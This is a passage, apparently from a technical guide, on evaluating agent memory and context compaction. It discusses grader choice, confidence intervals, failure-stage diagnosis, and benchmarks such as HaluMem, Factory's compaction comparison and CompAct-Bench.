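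| Wrong | The agent opened nothing. | It trusted a damaged summary or invented the detail. |
| "I don't know" | The agent opened nothing. | It didn't think to search. |

### Choosing a grader

A program that accepts only the exact string "7 of 50,000 requests failed" would reject "Seven of the 50,000 requests failed", which is just as accurate. A model judge would probably accept the rewording, but it might also accept "about 500 ms" when the original value was 483 ms.

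*We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) measured this leniency in GPT-4o-mini, the judge in many published LoCoMo results. Penfield Labs gave it deliberately wrong answers to 1,540 questions. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic and missed every detail. A compaction summary tends to produce this kind of vague answer. The audit, which is not peer-reviewed, also found 99 errors in the answer key, so even a perfect memory would score only about 93.6%.

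Simple programs that grade answers can also make mistakes. AutoMem, which develops a memory system, found that its evaluator compared dates incorrectly. Fixing this raised the system's score on questions about time from 22.2% to 92.06%. For another category of questions, the evaluator searched each answer for an empty string, which every text contains, so the system scored 100% whatever it answered.

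The best grader depends on the kind of detail:

| Detail | Grader | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error code, identifier or path | exact match on the value, whatever the surrounding words | "The code was E4127." | "E4172" |
| Measurement | a program that compares the number and unit | "0.483 seconds" for 483 ms | "about 500 ms" |
| Date or time | a program that converts both to one time zone | "20:00 in Paris" for 18:00 UTC in October | "18:00" with no time zone |
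| Instruction or prohibition | a checklist that a model marks item by item | "No writes to billing_ledger until 18:00 UTC" | "Writes are scheduled for 18:00 UTC" |
| Quotation | character-by-character comparison with the record | identical text | any changed word inside the quotation marks |
| Reason for a decision | a model that sees the original, with people checking a sample | a faithful paraphrase | a plausible reason that nobody gave |
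| Detail that never appeared | a model that checks for any invented value, with people checking a sample | "I found no p99 figure." | "p99 was 610 ms." |

The checklist for the ban on early writes would include the action, table, time, time zone, date and the fact that it is a ban. Before using any grader, a builder should test it on answers with known faults, including "438 ms", "about 500 ms" and an empty reply.

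### How many probes are enough

If an agent answers 45 of 50 probes correctly, its score is 90%, but its true accuracy could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the likely range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured score, n is the number of probes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 45 correct answers out of 50 (p = 0.9), the range is about 79% to 96%. A second design with 48 correct answers would have a range of about 87% to 99%. The ranges overlap widely, and a difference of three answers could easily be chance.

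With 500 probes, a score of 90% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 87% to 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracies of 90% and 95%, a builder would need roughly 430 probes per design. Giving both designs the same probes can reduce this number, because the builder can then compare them on just the probes that only one design got right. If there are ten such probes and one design is right on nine of them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

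Published comparisons often don't account for this uncertainty. Penfield reports in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between memory systems on individual LoCoMo categories are indistinguishable from noise.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent, but probes that depend on the same summary tend to succeed or fail together. A rough correction is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

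Here m is the number of probes per summary and r is the correlation between their results. If 50 probes share five summaries and r is 0.3, they give about as much information as 14 independent probes, and the range for a score of 90% widens to about 64% to 98%. In Saha's repeated-compaction test, each summary contained either all ten facts or none, which would make r equal to 1. Testing more compactions is therefore more useful than asking more questions about the same one.

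Even a perfect score can be weak evidence that an agent avoids rare but serious errors. An agent that invents nothing in 50 independent probes about missing details could still invent them up to about 6% of the time.

### Finding the stage at fault

When a probe fails, the builder can follow the detail through four places:

| Where to look | What a problem there means |
|---|---|
| Archive | The tool cut off its output, or the harness didn't save it. |
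| Summary | Compaction dropped or changed the detail, or left out the pointer. |
| Search results | The search missed the record, or the agent never searched. |
| Answer | The model had the correct text and misread or ignored it. |

With planted details, a program can do most of these checks by searching for the exact value. But a detail missing from the summary doesn't by itself explain a wrong answer, because the agent could still have found the original. To find which stage caused the error, the builder can correct one stage at a time and ask again. If the agent answers correctly after the builder adds r0116 to its search results, the search was at fault.

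The builder should compare the answer with the original, not with the summary, because an agent may faithfully repeat a figure that compaction changed.

#### HaluMem

HaluMem applies this approach to systems that extract facts from chats. Each system receives conversations with 20 invented users, averaging 160,000 tokens per user. The benchmark also includes a list of nearly 15,000 annotated facts. GPT-4o checks which facts the system stored, whether it recorded later changes, and whether its answers were correct. A longer version adds unrelated chat to bring each user's history to about a million tokens.

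| System | Facts stored | Changes recorded | Correct answers | Correct answers, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% | 50.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 28.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 33.6% |

Supermemory and Mem0 answered almost the same share of questions correctly in the shorter version, but Mem0 recorded more of the changes. Most failed updates were omissions. Chen and colleagues explain that a system can't update a fact it never stored, so improving the update step alone would achieve little.

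In the longer version of the test, Mem0 stored only 3.2% of the facts but still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly. Much of that score probably comes from the questions about unmentioned details. They make up almost a quarter of the test, and a system with an empty memory can get them right by answering "I don't know."

Several people who worked on HaluMem also worked on MemOS, the system that scored highest on it. The benchmark measures whether a system stored a fact's meaning, so a builder who needs exact values has to add stricter graders. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), for example, has a separate category for long or structured values that an agent cuts short or copies with wrong characters.

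On the same benchmark, *MemReader* (2026) reports that a newer system stored 96.6% of the facts and recorded 94.6% of the changes. MemOS still gave more correct answers, so storing information well doesn't guarantee that a system will recall it correctly.

#### Later methods

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traced failures in a system that remembers both text and images. The researchers replaced each stage's output with a correct version and checked whether this fixed the answer, which identified the source of 394 out of 467 failures. Of those 394, 34% began during retrieval, 18% when writing to memory, 10% when updating it, and 38% when the model answered.

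In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 61% to 62% of errors in three memory systems occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The two papers use different tests and define retrieval errors differently. If irrelevant records mislead the model even though the right record is among the results, MemDoctor counts a retrieval error, while MemSyco-Bench counts an error after retrieval. Percentages are therefore comparable only between tests that define the stages in the same way.

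Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in memories and measured their effects. For comparison, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. Of 267 answers that became wrong after a planted error, 209 became correct again when the researchers restored the fact. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after the reordering. Without these checks, the researchers would have blamed the planted errors for all 267 wrong answers.

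Automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people identify the first decisive mistake in each of 160 failures, then asked models to find it. Even with the correct answer available, GPT-5.4 using its best method identified the faulty step only 46% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) notes that an apparent answering failure may be a grading mistake, so the builder should check the grader before changing the agent.

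### Factory's comparison of three methods

Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) uses probes to compare the compaction method Factory sells with methods from Anthropic and OpenAI. Factory published the judge's instructions and main scoring criteria, but not the sessions, probes or code, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

The test used 36,611 messages from real software projects. At each of several hundred points, Factory compressed the same history with all three methods. It then asked four questions, about a fact, the files involved, a past decision and the next step. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 5 without information about which method had produced them.

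| Method | Overall | Accuracy | File tracking | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 3.70 | 4.04 | 2.45 | 98.6% |
| Anthropic | 3.44 | 3.74 | 2.33 | 98.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.35 | 3.43 | 2.19 | 99.3% |

All three methods tracked files poorly. This finding is more credible than the ranking because it also counts against Factory's own product. The harness can keep an exact list of every file the agent reads or changes, so a builder doesn't have to rely on a summary for this.

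The ranking is harder to interpret. Factory's summaries kept 1.4% of the tokens and OpenAI's kept 0.7%, so Factory's method had twice as much room for details. Factory gives no confidence intervals. It also says the overall score is an unweighted average of six measures, but averaging the published figures gives 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72, which don't match the overall scores it reports. This may be because some measures apply only to certain questions.

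The judge also scored leniently. One probe asked for the error code and endpoint (the address of the failing service) that had started a debugging session. The answer based on OpenAI's method gave neither, only "an authentication issue", but it scored 3.2 out of 5. A grader that required the exact details would have given it zero. The judge received the correct answer only "when available", and without it a judge can't check whether a precise-looking detail is right.

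### Why a good task score is not enough

An agent can finish a task without remembering its history, and CompAct-Bench shows how much the workspace can help. In this test by Chen and colleagues, an agent resumes a task from a compressed history. In one experiment, the agent received the original task and the workspace from partway through, with no history or summary.

| Point of interruption | Coding, no summary | Coding, with summary | Web research, no summary | Web research, with summary |
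|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 66.7% | 64.0% | 26.9% | 52.9% |
| Halfway | 58.1% | 72.7% | 15.4% | 42.6% |
| Three quarters of the way | 71.9% | 86.1% | 7.4% | 34.6% |

The coding agent often succeeded without any memory because its earlier edits were still in the files. The research agent had no such record, so it depended much more on the summary. A high coding score is therefore weak evidence that a summary kept the details.

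Chen and colleagues also listed the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol made these judgments, and the researchers reviewed a sample.

Agents sometimes recovered from a poor summary. In one task, an agent had to find the publisher of an article about a literary critic. After 145 rounds of searching, it had no candidate, although the article had appeared in its search results. Eleven of the twelve summarising models left the article out of their summaries. Agents using ten of those eleven summaries found it again in 9 to 30 actions, whereas the original agent had needed another 49. The summaries had evidently left out enough failed leads to make the search easier.

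The twelfth summary, by GPT-5.6 Sol, named the article, and the agent reached the answer in three actions. The summary also gave the wrong volume, year and page numbers, marked as needing confirmation, which the agent corrected on the journal's website. The task score was perfect despite these invented details, which an agent without web access might have repeated.

CompAct-Bench gives each summarising model about the same amount of space, which is one advantage it has over Factory's test for comparing models. But the 95% intervals for the top two models, Claude Opus 5 (62.0% to 74.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (59.0% to 72.0%), overlap widely.

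*MemGym* (2026) tries to score memory separately from reasoning, retrieval and tool use in tasks such as coding and web research. A builder can do something similar by pairing each important probe with an action. *When Does Memory Help?* tests actions, scoring an agent by the final state of a simulated system instead of by its answers.

The tester could set the clock to 17:40 UTC in a copy of the migration agent's system and ask the agent to finish the remaining tables. In another copy, the tester could ask it when writes may begin. An agent that answers "18:00 UTC" but writes at 17:40 has remembered the rule and failed to follow it. If the agent waits out of caution but gives the wrong time, the first test alone would miss a faulty memory that could cause a mistake later.
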